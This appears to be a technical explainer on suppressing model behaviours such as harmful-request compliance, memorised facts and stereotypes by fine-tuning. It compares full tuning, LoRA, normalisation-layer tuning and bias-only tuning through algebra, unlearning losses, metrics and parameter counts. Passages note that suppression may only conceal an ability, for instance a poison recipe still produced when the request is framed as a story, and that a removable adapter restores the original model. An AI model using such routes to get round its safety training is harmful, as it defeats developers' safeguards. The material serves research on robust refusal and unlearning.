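# Suppressing a behaviour by fine-tuning: full tuning, LoRA, normalisation-layer tuning and bias-only tuning compared

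## What is being compared, and what is it to suppress a behaviour by training?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers mostly use it to teach a model a skill or a manner of answering, but they also use it to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, reciting certain facts, or producing stereotypes about groups of people. They must choose which of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, may change. This can be all of them or fewer than one in a thousand.

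The four fine-tuning regimes compared here are full tuning, LoRA, normalisation-layer tuning and bias-only tuning. No study appears to have compared all four on one suppression task with equal numbers of trained parameters. Existing studies cover two or three regimes at a time, on different models and with different targets.

The choice of regime is separate from the choice of training signal. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a review of more than 180 papers on removing knowledge from models, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) treat "how should parameters change?" and "which parameters should change?" as independent questions. A developer can use any of the four regimes either to teach refusal or to remove a fact.

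### One transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 successive blocks, according to a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each block adds to it rather than replacing it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the final vector.

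A block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. With $x$ for the incoming vector, the Llama arrangement is

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad y = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

Most of the computation inside both parts is multiplication by weight matrices. In attention, three matrices turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the first takes in, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. The MLP's matrices expand the vector (to 14,336 entries in Llama 3.1 8B) and contract it again, with a non-linear function in between. Some models add a bias term after such a multiplication, which is a learned constant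 $b$ that is the same for every input, so the layer computes $Wx + b$ instead of $Wx$.

Normalisation keeps the size of the numbers steady. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies two learned vectors:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector $g$ is the gain, one learned multiplier per coordinate, and $b$ is an offset, which counts as a bias term. The newer form, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and has no offset:

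$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = g_j \, \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) reports that the Llama family, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and most other open-weight language models released after 2023 use this normalisation.

Real models depart from this plan, so the same regime, such as training "the normalisation layers", covers somewhat different parameters from one model to the next. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP, whereas Llama normalises their inputs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the first half of the OLMo 2 block as $h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x))$. Some models also normalise the queries and keys inside attention, with separate gains. *Cracks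 in the Foundation* (2026) finds this in Olmo 2 and 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes how Qwen3.5 uses full attention only in every fourth layer and linear attention, which takes less compute, in the other three.

### The four regimes

- Full tuning allows every parameter to change.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices.
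- Normalisation-layer tuning trains only the parameters of the LayerNorm or RMSNorm layers.
- Bias-only tuning, or BitFit, trains only the bias terms.

How thin LoRA's matrices are determines the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions it can use. As He, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, LoRA is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs few such directions.

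Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) introduced BitFit in the paper *BitFit*. They developed it on BERT, a model that fills in missing words and is used mainly to classify text. They froze all weight matrices and gains, and trained the bias terms (under 0.1% of BERT's parameters) together with a small new classifier on top. The bias terms include the LayerNorm offsets, so on a model like BERT, BitFit overlaps with normalisation-layer tuning, which trains both those offsets and the gains. Models with RMSNorm don't have these offsets, so the overlap disappears.

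### Models without bias terms

BERT has a bias term after each of its weight matrices and an offset in each LayerNorm. Many current models have neither. Llama 3.1 8B is configured without biases in attention or the MLP, and it uses RMSNorm, which has no offset. *OPEN-1B* (2026) states that the architecture of Open-1B, a newer open model, excludes all bias terms, including in its RMSNorm. The OLMo 2 report describes the same exclusion. For OLMo 3, Hugging Face's *OLMo3* documentation gives "no bias" as the default for all four attention matrices.

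The Qwen series dropped its biases in stages. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the developers first removed them from most layers but kept them for queries, keys and values, hoping to improve performance on texts longer than those in training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, uses the model reports and reference code to show that Qwen2 still had these biases and Qwen3 dropped them. Türkoğlu also finds that 47 architectures in Hugging Face's widely used library reuse at least one core block of Llama's code. This count is only a rough sign of how far the bias-free design has spread, partly because developers often write new models for the library by editing old ones, and because reused code can still have its bias setting turned on.

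One exception is *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which started from Llama's design but put biases into every linear layer, because removing them made a 1.3-billion-parameter model worse.

BitFit in its original form has nothing to train in Llama 3.1 8B or Open-1B. A developer can add new bias vectors, set them to zero so that the model's behaviour is unchanged at first, and train those. This is reasonable, but it adds parameters that the model's main training never used, so results from BERT may not carry over. In Qwen2, the original method would train only the biases for the queries, keys and values.

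In a model without bias terms, normalisation-layer tuning may still have gains to train, but it has no offsets. The first OLMo models used a LayerNorm without any learned parameters, so they have nothing for normalisation-layer tuning to train either.

### Suppression and erasure

Let $B$ be the set of answers that display the target behaviour, and $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability of the behaviour on that prompt is

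$$P_\theta(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training suppresses a behaviour if it lowers the probability of that behaviour, averaged over the prompts that matter. The underlying ability need not disappear. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison when asked directly, but still give the recipe when the request is part of a story.

Erasure is a stronger claim than suppression. In machine unlearning, the field that studies erasure, the ideal standard is the model that the same training would have produced without the unwanted data. Retraining a large language model to obtain that standard is generally infeasible, so Qiu and colleagues set a more practical goal, that the model should no longer retain the content of a forget set (the examples to be forgotten) but should keep everything else. A low probability of the behaviour on some list of prompts is weak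 evidence that a developer has met this goal.

Fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour more easily than it erases it. Ben-Zaken and colleagues distinguish learning a new ability from exposing one the model already has, and they take the success of updates as small as theirs as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly exposes existing abilities. If so, training a model against a behaviour may mainly conceal it. This is a guess, since their experiments taught BERT to perform language tasks and did not try to remove any behaviour.

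If LoRA's trained addition is kept separate from the frozen matrix, anyone who can switch it off gets the original model back. Qiu and colleagues note this weakness in all methods that confine unlearning to added modules. Merging the addition into the matrix means it can no longer simply be switched off, but does not show that the knowledge has gone.

How much this matters depends on the target, and three cases recur in the literature. In refusal training, the developer usually wants suppression, because the chemistry behind a dangerous request also has harmless uses. With facts, such as a private address or the text of a copyrighted novel, the aim is often erasure, and suppression is a substitute for it. Stereotypes fit the definition less neatly. The target is a skew in the model's probabilities, such as a tendency to make the nurse a woman and the engineer a man, and success means evening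 out the probabilities of the two options more than driving either to zero.

### Training signals

The simplest signal is supervised training on replacement answers. The developer pairs each unwanted prompt $x$ with a better answer $y^{+}$, perhaps a refusal, and trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{sup}} = -\log P_\theta(y^{+} \mid x).$$

This loss falls as the replacement, a refusal, becomes more probable. It has no term for the unwanted answer. Training still suppresses that answer because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, so raising the probability of the refusal lowers the combined probability of the others.

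Preference training uses a pair, a preferred answer $y^{+}$ and a rejected one $y^{-}$. In a widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

$P_0$ is the original model, the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two answers. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can improve while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability may go to other answers that nobody chose.

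For forgetting facts there is often no obvious replacement, and developers then raise the ordinary training loss on the forget set. On its own this tends to damage the model. As Qiu and colleagues point out, much of the text in a forget set has nothing to do with the target knowledge, and the method pushes down all of it. Most methods therefore add a term for a retain set, the examples whose content should stay. With $f$ for a forget example and $r$ for a retain example, the developer minimises

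$$L_{\text{forget}} = \log P_\theta(y_f \mid x_f) - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_r \mid x_r),$$

averaged over both sets, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of keeping against losing. The first term has no floor: a probability can always move closer to zero, and the logarithm rewards every further step. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) repairs this by keeping only the rejected half of preference training:

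$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(y_f \mid x_f)}{P_0(y_f \mid x_f)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

At the start of training the ratio is 1, and each example affects the update as strongly as in the plain method. The effect weakens as the ratio shrinks, so examples the model has already unlearned contribute less and less. Other methods act on the model's internal activations or use rewards to train it to give suitable answers.

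### Measuring suppression and side effects

Every comparison of fine-tuning regimes needs to measure both how well each regime suppresses the target behaviour and what side effects it has. If we measured only suppression, a model that produces nothing but gibberish would get a perfect score, and if we measured only side effects, so would a model that had not been fine-tuned at all.

Suppression has to be tested on prompts that were not used in training, since a model can learn to refuse only the prompts it was trained on. For refusal, the usual measure is the share of new harmful requests that the model still answers. For facts, researchers reword the questions, translate them or ask them in reverse, and compare the answers with the truth. Multiple-choice questions can reveal knowledge that free answers conceal, because the model cannot give an irrelevant reply, though it may guess correctly.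 Some measures use the model's probabilities instead of its written answers. The truth ratio, for example, compares the likelihood of the correct answer with that of wrong ones, which should be almost equal if the model lacks the knowledge. For stereotypes, a common test compares the probabilities of two sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

Side effects are changes that the training was not meant to produce. Standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or reasoning detect broad damage. Testing neighbouring knowledge is more sensitive. Qiu and colleagues divide the retain set into a world set of general information and a neighbour set that is close in meaning to the forgotten material. In one study of forgetting the Harry Potter books, the neighbours were mythology and details of the film productions. Refusal training also needs a check for needless refusals, such as declining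 to explain how to kill a stalled computer process.

The last measure, KL divergence, needs no right answers at all. It compares the next-token probabilities of the original and the tuned model on ordinary text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} P_0(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_0(v \mid x)}{P_\theta(v \mid x)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and the reported figure is an average over many positions. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 90% while the tuned model gives it 60%. Both models still favour the correct answer, so a benchmark that scores only the top choice records no change. The KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). It cannot tell whether a shift does any harm, which is why it supplements the other tests and does not replace them.

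## What can each regime change inside the network?

Fine-tuning can change a model's answer to a prompt only by changing what some layer computes on that prompt. The four regimes allow different changes, and a few lines of algebra are enough to compare them for a single layer.

### One layer under four regimes

Take a normalisation layer followed by a weight matrix with a bias term:

$$y = W(g \odot n(x)) + b.$$

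Here $n(x)$ is the normalised input before the gain $g$ rescales it. Let $z = g \odot n(x)$ stand for the vector that the matrix receives. Each regime can add the following to the output $y$:

| Regime | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|
| Bias-only tuning | $\Delta b$ |
| Normalisation-layer tuning (gains) | $W(\Delta g \odot n(x))$ |
| LoRA | $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAz$ |
| Full tuning (of $W$ alone) | $\Delta W z$ |

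The bias change does not depend on $x$. If it lowers an output by 2 on a request for a poison recipe, it lowers that output by 2 on every other prompt.

The effect of a gain change does depend on the input, but each gain scales only one coordinate. The output changes by $\sum_j \Delta g_j\, n(x)_j\, W_j$, where $W_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. Training a gain therefore scales a whole column of the matrix and cannot make the layer respond to a new combination of coordinates. It also affects several matrices at once. In a Llama block, the query, key and value matrices all read from one normalisation layer, so lowering a gain to change the values also changes the queries and keys. In a LayerNorm model, a change $\Delta c$ in the offset adds $W\Delta c$ to the output, which is again the same for every input.

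In LoRA, $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. Multiplying $z$ by $A$ gives its dot product with each row, and multiplying by $B$ converts those $r$ numbers into a change in the output. If $z$ is perpendicular to every row of $A$, the change is zero. The developer chooses the constant $\alpha$, and He and colleagues explain that dividing it by $r$ makes the size of the update depend mainly on $\alpha$ and not on the rank.

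Full tuning allows $\Delta W$ to be any matrix and can change $g$ and $b$ at the same time, so it can do everything the other regimes can. It is still limited by the linearity of $\Delta W$, which means that the change $\Delta W$ makes on the sum of two inputs is the sum of the changes it makes on each.

Rank and parameter count are separate restrictions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 LoRA update trains 8,192 numbers and can change the output along only one direction. The normalisation layer that feeds the same matrix has only 4,096 gains, but changing them all can amount to a full-rank update because each gain rescales a different column. However, gain tuning cannot choose the directions of the update, which are fixed by the existing columns.

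### A worked example

Let the layer have two inputs and two outputs, with both gains at 1, no bias, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits the rescaling that a real normalisation layer would do. On the trigger input, $(1,0)$, the layer gives $y = (2,1)$. The unwanted behaviour is the high first output, $y_1$, which training must reduce from 2 to 0. An unrelated input, $(0,1)$, gives $(1,3)$. A third input, $(0.5,1)$, overlaps with the trigger and gives $(2,3.5)$. Ideally, training would change only $y_1$ on the trigger.

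| | Trigger $(1,0)$ | Unrelated $(0,1)$ | Overlapping $(0.5,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | $(2,\,1)$ | $(1,\,3)$ | $(2,\,3.5)$ |
| Bias of −2 on $y_1$ | $(0,\,1)$ | $(-1,\,3)$ | $(0,\,3.5)$ |
| First gain set to 0 | $(0,\,0)$ | $(1,\,3)$ | $(1,\,3)$ |
| Rank-1 update | $(0,\,1)$ | $(1,\,3)$ | $(1,\,3.5)$ |

The bias achieves the goal on the trigger but also lowers $y_1$ on the unrelated input from 1 to −1. Setting the first gain to 0 leaves the outputs on the unrelated input unchanged but removes $y_2$ on the trigger. No other gain would do better, because the layer's outputs on the trigger are $2g_1$ and $g_1$, so one is zero only when the other is.

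The rank-1 update, with $B = (-2,0)$ as a column, $A = (1,0)$ as a row and $\alpha/r = 1$, avoids both problems but still lowers $y_1$ on the overlapping input from 2 to 1. Full tuning of $W$ would have the same limitation. The overlapping input is half the trigger plus the unrelated input, so any change to $W$ that preserves the output on the unrelated input must change the output on the overlapping input by half as much as it changes the output on the trigger.

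Full tuning can get round this by changing the bias as well. With $(2,3)$ as the first row of $W$ and a bias of −2, $y_1$ is 0, 1 and 2 on the three inputs, as wanted. But on a fourth input, $(0,2)$, which the developer left out, $y_1$ wrongly rises from 2 to 4.

A real layer has far more dimensions than this. With 4,096 dimensions, an $A$ with a single row can be perpendicular to many inputs at once and still respond to the trigger, provided the trigger is not a linear combination of the inputs to be kept. Two random directions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Prompts that resemble the trigger are harder to separate from it. A question about killing a stalled computer process and one about killing a person probably produce internal vectors that overlap far more than random ones do.

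### What training gets from one token

The updates in the example were hand-picked. Training instead finds them using gradients, and the gradient from a single token has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update.

Let $L$ be the loss and $\delta = \partial L/\partial y$, the vector that records how the loss responds to each output of the layer. The entry $W_{ij}$ multiplies $z_j$ and contributes only to $y_i$. By the chain rule,

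$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i z_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta z^{\top}.$$

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) gives this derivation. Every row of the gradient is a multiple of $z$, so the gradient has rank 1. In the worked example, if the loss on the trigger is $y_1$, then $\delta = (1,0)$ and $z = (1,0)$. The gradient has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and one step of size 2 on $W$ produces the rank-1 update in the table.

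A prompt of $T$ tokens contributes a sum of $T$ such products. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens* that the resulting gradient has rank at most $T$. The rank of a sum can't exceed the sum of the ranks, so plain gradient descent can build a high-rank update only by accumulating tokens, examples and steps. Eight examples of 512 tokens supply 4,096 products, enough in principle for a full-rank change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Full tuning can then use every direction, while LoRA is limited to $r$ of them. The number of directions that real updates use substantially has to be measured.

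The same token gives the other regimes less to work with. Summed over tokens $t$, the gradients for the bias and the gain are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_t \delta_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \sum_t (W^{\top}\delta_t) \odot n(x_t).$$

The bias gradient doesn't include the layer's input. Suppose a forget example pushes the output one way with $\delta$, and a retain example pushes it back with $-\delta$. The two cancel in the bias, which doesn't change, but they leave the weight matrix with an update that separates the examples, $\delta(z_f - z_r)^{\top}$, where $z_f$ and $z_r$ are the layer's inputs on the two examples. LoRA falls between bias tuning and full tuning because the gradient for $B$ depends on the input only through $Az$, the $r$ numbers that $A$ computes from it. This is why He and colleagues describe LoRA as a gradient compressor.

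Katz and colleagues also examine these gradients when a single fact is edited into a model. In the first matrix of the MLP, the update adds or subtracts copies of the inputs, so that hidden units respond more or less strongly to similar inputs. In the second matrix, it moves the output towards the vector for the desired next token. Katz and colleagues call the first effect "imprint" and the second "shift". Refusal training would presumably do something similar, with the opening words of a refusal as the desired tokens. On this account, bias-only tuning can still produce the shift but not the imprint.

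### How a constant shift can become selective

The algebra so far covers only one layer, so it understates what bias-only tuning can do. Later layers are nonlinear and can make a constant shift affect some inputs more than others.

The simplest case is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that in the worked example the unrelated input had produced $y_1 = -1$ instead of 1, and that a ReLU comes next. A bias of −2 lowers $y_1$ on the trigger from 2 to 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 instead of 2. On the unrelated input, $y_1$ falls from −1 to −3, but the ReLU outputs 0 either way. So a bias can switch off a hidden unit that is active on the trigger without affecting inputs on which the unit was already inactive. Most current language models use smoother functions, which makes this selectivity approximate.

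A bias change can also act through attention. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so adding $\Delta b_q$ to the queries changes the score of position $j$ by $\Delta b_q \cdot k_j$, which depends on the key $k_j$. The model then attends more to tokens whose keys point in the direction of $\Delta b_q$. Changing the key bias shifts all the scores for a given query equally, which has no effect because attention weights depend only on differences between scores. Consistent with this, Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that BERT's key biases did not move at all in training, while the query biases and those of the MLP's expanding matrix moved most. The shifts do not cancel in models such as Llama and Qwen, which rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, because the added term then varies with position.

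Changing the value bias adds the same vector to the attention output at every token, because the attention weights sum to one. This has the same direct effect as a steering vector, a constant that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, so any difference in effect between inputs has to come from later layers.

### What the expressivity theorems prove

How far could such tricks go in principle? Three theorems give answers for idealised networks, one for each of the restricted regimes.

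In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) consider a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and frozen, so only the hidden biases can change. They prove that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, and any tolerance for error, a wide enough layer will almost certainly have some setting of the biases that approximates the function. In the proof, a very wide random layer contains, by chance, a small group of units whose weights nearly match those of a network that computes the desired function. Very negative biases silence all the other units.

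They call the widths in the proof "exceedingly massive" and present the theorem as a statement about existence. Their experiments needed much narrower networks. A random layer of 32,000 units learned seven image-classification tasks, with a separate set of biases for each. On most tasks it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, which had about 25 million trainable parameters. In another experiment, recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each step, failed to learn an oscillation through their biases alone when the frozen random weights were too small. Fully trained networks with the same number of trainable parameters did not have this problem.

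*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that a random ReLU network can reproduce a smaller target network exactly, on bounded inputs, by setting only the gains and offsets of its normalisation layers. To match a target of width $d$, the random network needs twice as many layers, with every second layer $d^2$ units wide. The proof makes the offsets large enough to keep every ReLU active, so two successive layers reduce to the product $W_2 \Gamma W_1$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of $d^2$ gains. Matching this product to the target's matrix gives $d^2$ linear equations in $d^2$ unknowns, which have a solution with probability 1 for random $W_1$ and $W_2$.

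This construction differs greatly from tuning the gains of a language model. With $d = 4{,}096$, it needs about 16.8 million gains in a single layer, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. It trains as many parameters as the target's matrices contain, so it does not show that a few parameters can replace many. It also depends on offsets, which RMSNorm lacks. Giannou and colleagues leave open whether gradient training would find the solution, and whether similar results hold for transformers or for fine-tuning trained networks.

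The theorem for LoRA allows arbitrary frozen weights, which brings it somewhat closer to practice. In *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zeng and Lee (2023) start with a linear model, a product of $k$ frozen matrices, and give each matrix an update of rank $r$. If $E$ is the difference between the target matrix and the frozen product, then under mild conditions the smallest error LoRA can reach is the $(kr+1)$-th largest singular value of $E$. The singular values measure how large $E$ is along its successive main directions. The ranks therefore add up across layers, so 32 layers with rank-8 updates can correct 256 directions.

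With ReLUs between the layers, and with the biases trained as well, Zeng and Lee show that LoRA can exactly match a smaller target network if the rank is at least the adapted network's width times the target's depth, divided by the adapted network's depth. For a 32-layer network of width 4,096, rank 128 is enough to match any single-layer target. For a transformer and a target of the same size, a rank of half the embedding size is enough. That is 2,048 for Llama 3.1 8B, well above the ranks that developers normally choose. This result, too, shows only that a suitable update exists. Zeng and Lee do not address whether training finds it or whether it generalises.

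All three theorems are about imitating an arbitrary target, which is more than suppression requires. Making a model refuse some requests is a much smaller change and may need far fewer parameters or a far lower rank. The theorems also do not cover side effects. A regime that can express any function can express the original model with one behaviour removed, but also a model with that behaviour removed and many others damaged. Which of them training produces depends on the examples and on what constrains the remaining behaviour.

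### Does tuning fewer parameters act as regularisation?

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that tuning a few parameters and freezing the rest acts as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting accidental features of its training examples.

They begin by writing the restriction as an equation. Let $\theta_0$ be the original parameters, $\theta$ the tuned ones, and $M$ a mask with a 1 for each parameter that may change and a 0 for each that may not. Freezing then means that

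$$\lVert (I-M)(\theta - \theta_0)\rVert^2 = 0.$$

Training under this constraint minimises an upper bound on a different problem, in which the squared distance on the left is a penalty added to the loss. Next they average over random masks that let each parameter change with probability $p$. The penalty becomes $(1-p)\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, a pull back towards the original model that strengthens as $p$ falls. From this they derive a bound on stability, which here means how much the loss on one training example changes if that example is left out of training:

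$$\text{expected change} \le \frac{2\rho^2}{\left(\Lambda_{\min} + 2(1-p)\right)N}.$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can vary with the parameters, and $\Lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature of the loss at the solution. A smaller $p$ reduces both this bound and a matching bound on the gap between training error and error on new data.

The argument may help explain why restricted regimes overfit less than full tuning, but it can't be used to rank the restricted regimes against each other. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, LoRA trained 0.91% of the parameters and BitFit 0.09%, and the bounds the formula gives for these two values differ by less than 1%. The proof also averages over random masks, so it can't be used to decide which parameters to train, and bias terms or gains are far from a random sample. LoRA fits the scheme only indirectly.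 Fu and colleagues treat its two thin matrices as part of an enlarged model in which everything else stays frozen, but once the developer merges them into the original matrix, every entry of that matrix may have changed.

A more serious gap is that the original penalty covers only the frozen parameters, which do not move anyway. It does not limit how far the trained parameters move or what they affect. In the worked example, each of the three updates changes one of the layer's eight parameters: the bias goes from 0 to −2, the gain from 1 to 0, or, after merging, the top left weight from 2 to 0. The updates are equally sparse, but their side effects are quite different. The stability bound also concerns new data of the same kind as the training data, while someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly worries about prompts of other kinds.

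The experimental support is modest. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on seven language tasks with ten random seeds each. The average standard deviation across seeds was slightly lower under LoRA (2.24 points) and BitFit (2.43) than under full tuning (2.60). Training a random 0.5% of the parameters averaged 74.55 in their main results, against 74.78 for full tuning, although they write that it beats full tuning. When they varied the share of parameters trained by their own selection method, results grew steadier as the share fell, until too few parameters were trained to fit the training data and performance dropped sharply.

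Ben-Zaken and colleagues report a clearer sign of regularisation in BERT, where the gap between training and test error was substantially smaller for bias-only tuning (BitFit) than for full tuning. But when they replaced the bias terms with the same number of parameters scattered at random through the model, the average score fell from 82.4 to 78.5, so the drop must come from which parameters they trained.

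## What must be held equal for a fair comparison?

Comparisons between the four regimes rarely keep the number of trained parameters equal, although Ben-Zaken and colleagues did so in their test with randomly scattered parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, full tuning trains about 30,000 times as many parameters as normalisation-layer tuning. The regimes also need different learning rates and can suppress the target behaviour to different degrees.

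### Parameter counts in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 8 key/value heads for the 8B model. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 128 entries for each head, so the keys and values are each 8 × 128 = 1,024 entries wide.

Each block has seven weight matrices. The query and attention output matrices map 4,096 entries to 4,096, and the key and value matrices map 4,096 to 1,024. Two MLP matrices map 4,096 to 14,336, and a third maps 14,336 back to 4,096. The counts follow from these shapes:

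- There are two normalisation layers in each of the 32 blocks and one after the last block, which makes 65 × 4,096 gains.
- Each output of a matrix gets one added bias term, since the model has none of its own, which makes 43,008 per block.
- For each unit of rank, LoRA trains one number per input and one per output of a matrix, or 81,920 per block at rank 1.

| Trainable part | Parameters | Share of the model |
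|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA, query matrices only | 262,144 | 0.0033% |
| Gains | 266,240 | 0.0033% |
| Added bias terms | 1,376,256 | 0.017% |
| Rank-1 LoRA, all seven matrices | 2,621,440 | 0.033% |
| Rank-16 LoRA, all seven matrices | 41,943,040 | 0.52% |
| Rank-256 LoRA, all seven matrices | 671,088,640 | 8.4% |
| Full tuning | 8,030,261,248 | 100% |

Developers normally train many more parameters with LoRA than they would with normalisation-layer or bias-only tuning. Hugging Face's practical guide *LoRA Without Regret* recommends rank 256 on all linear layers for supervised training and ranks of 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning. Rank 256 trains about 2,500 times as many parameters as there are normalisation gains, and nearly 500 times as many as there are bias terms. If LoRA at this rank suppresses a behaviour better than bias-only tuning does, the cause could be its low-rank form or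 the larger number of parameters it trains.

LoRA is the only regime in which a developer can freely adjust the number of trainable parameters, so it can be matched closely to the smaller regimes. Rank-1 LoRA on the query matrices has 1.5% fewer parameters than the normalisation gains, and rank-1 LoRA on all seven matrices in 17 of the 32 blocks has 1.2% more than the bias terms. Full tuning can't be matched this way because it trains every weight by definition, though researchers can train a random subset of the weights as a separate control.

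### Why equal counts are not equal capacity

Some parameters add nothing to what a regime can do. The 32,768 value biases in the count above are redundant, because a bias on the attention output matrix can produce the same constant shift. In rank-1 LoRA, doubling one thin matrix and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, so one number per adapted matrix is redundant too.

Where the trainable parameters sit matters more than how many there are. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, training them to follow instructions and to reason, and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. On Llama 3.1 8B, it compared rank-256 LoRA on attention alone (0.25 billion parameters) with rank-128 LoRA on the MLP alone (0.24 billion). Attention-only LoRA learned distinctly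 worse despite the similar parameter count. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters brought no further benefit.

Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible explanation. Early in training, a step on one example changes the model's prediction on another by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients. Layers with many parameters contribute most to that product, and the MLP has 81% of the weights in each Llama 3.1 8B block. LoRA on attention alone therefore reproduces only a small part of what full tuning would do.

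This is a problem for matching the gains' parameter count, because the near-perfect match in the table, LoRA on the query matrices, adapts only attention. If normalisation-layer tuning beat it, the placement of the adapters could be the reason. Rank-1 LoRA on all seven matrices in three blocks would also be close, at 245,760 parameters, and might well give a different result, so a convincing comparison would try several placements.

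Whether the number of trainable parameters matters also depends on the size of the dataset. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, while on larger ones the low ranks kept up at first but then learned more slowly. Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) reports a similar pattern from training Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes. With 1,000 examples, there was no systematic difference between the LoRA ranks and full tuning. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind, but ranks 8 and above did not.

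A rough estimate from Thinking Machines Lab can help judge how much capacity suppression needs. It assumes that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, that supervised training supplies about 1 bit per token, and that reinforcement learning supplies about 1 bit per attempt at a problem. By this estimate, one of the lab's reinforcement learning runs, with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, supplied about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA, with about 3 million parameters (apparently counting an adapter on the model's output matrix), had more than enough capacity for this and did as well as full tuning.

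By the same estimate, an imaginary dataset of 2,000 refusals, each 50 tokens long, would supply at most about 100,000 bits. The gains of Llama 3.1 8B could store five times that at 2 bits each. That is far from certain, because the 2-bit figure comes from training on synthetic data, not from tuning gains in a finished model. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the two smallest regimes are limited less by their number of parameters than by what those parameters can do, such as shifting every input by the same amount.

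### Equal learning rates are unfair too

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full tuning. A formula fitted to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. The ratio may be closer to 15 in runs of under about 100 steps, because one of LoRA's thin matrices starts at zero and the adapter changes slowly until that matrix has grown. He et al. report that LoRA typically uses rates 10 to 100 times those common in full tuning.

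A shared learning rate puts at least one tuning method at a disadvantage, and a shared batch size (the number of examples per step) can do the same. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full tuning, and raising LoRA's rank did not help.

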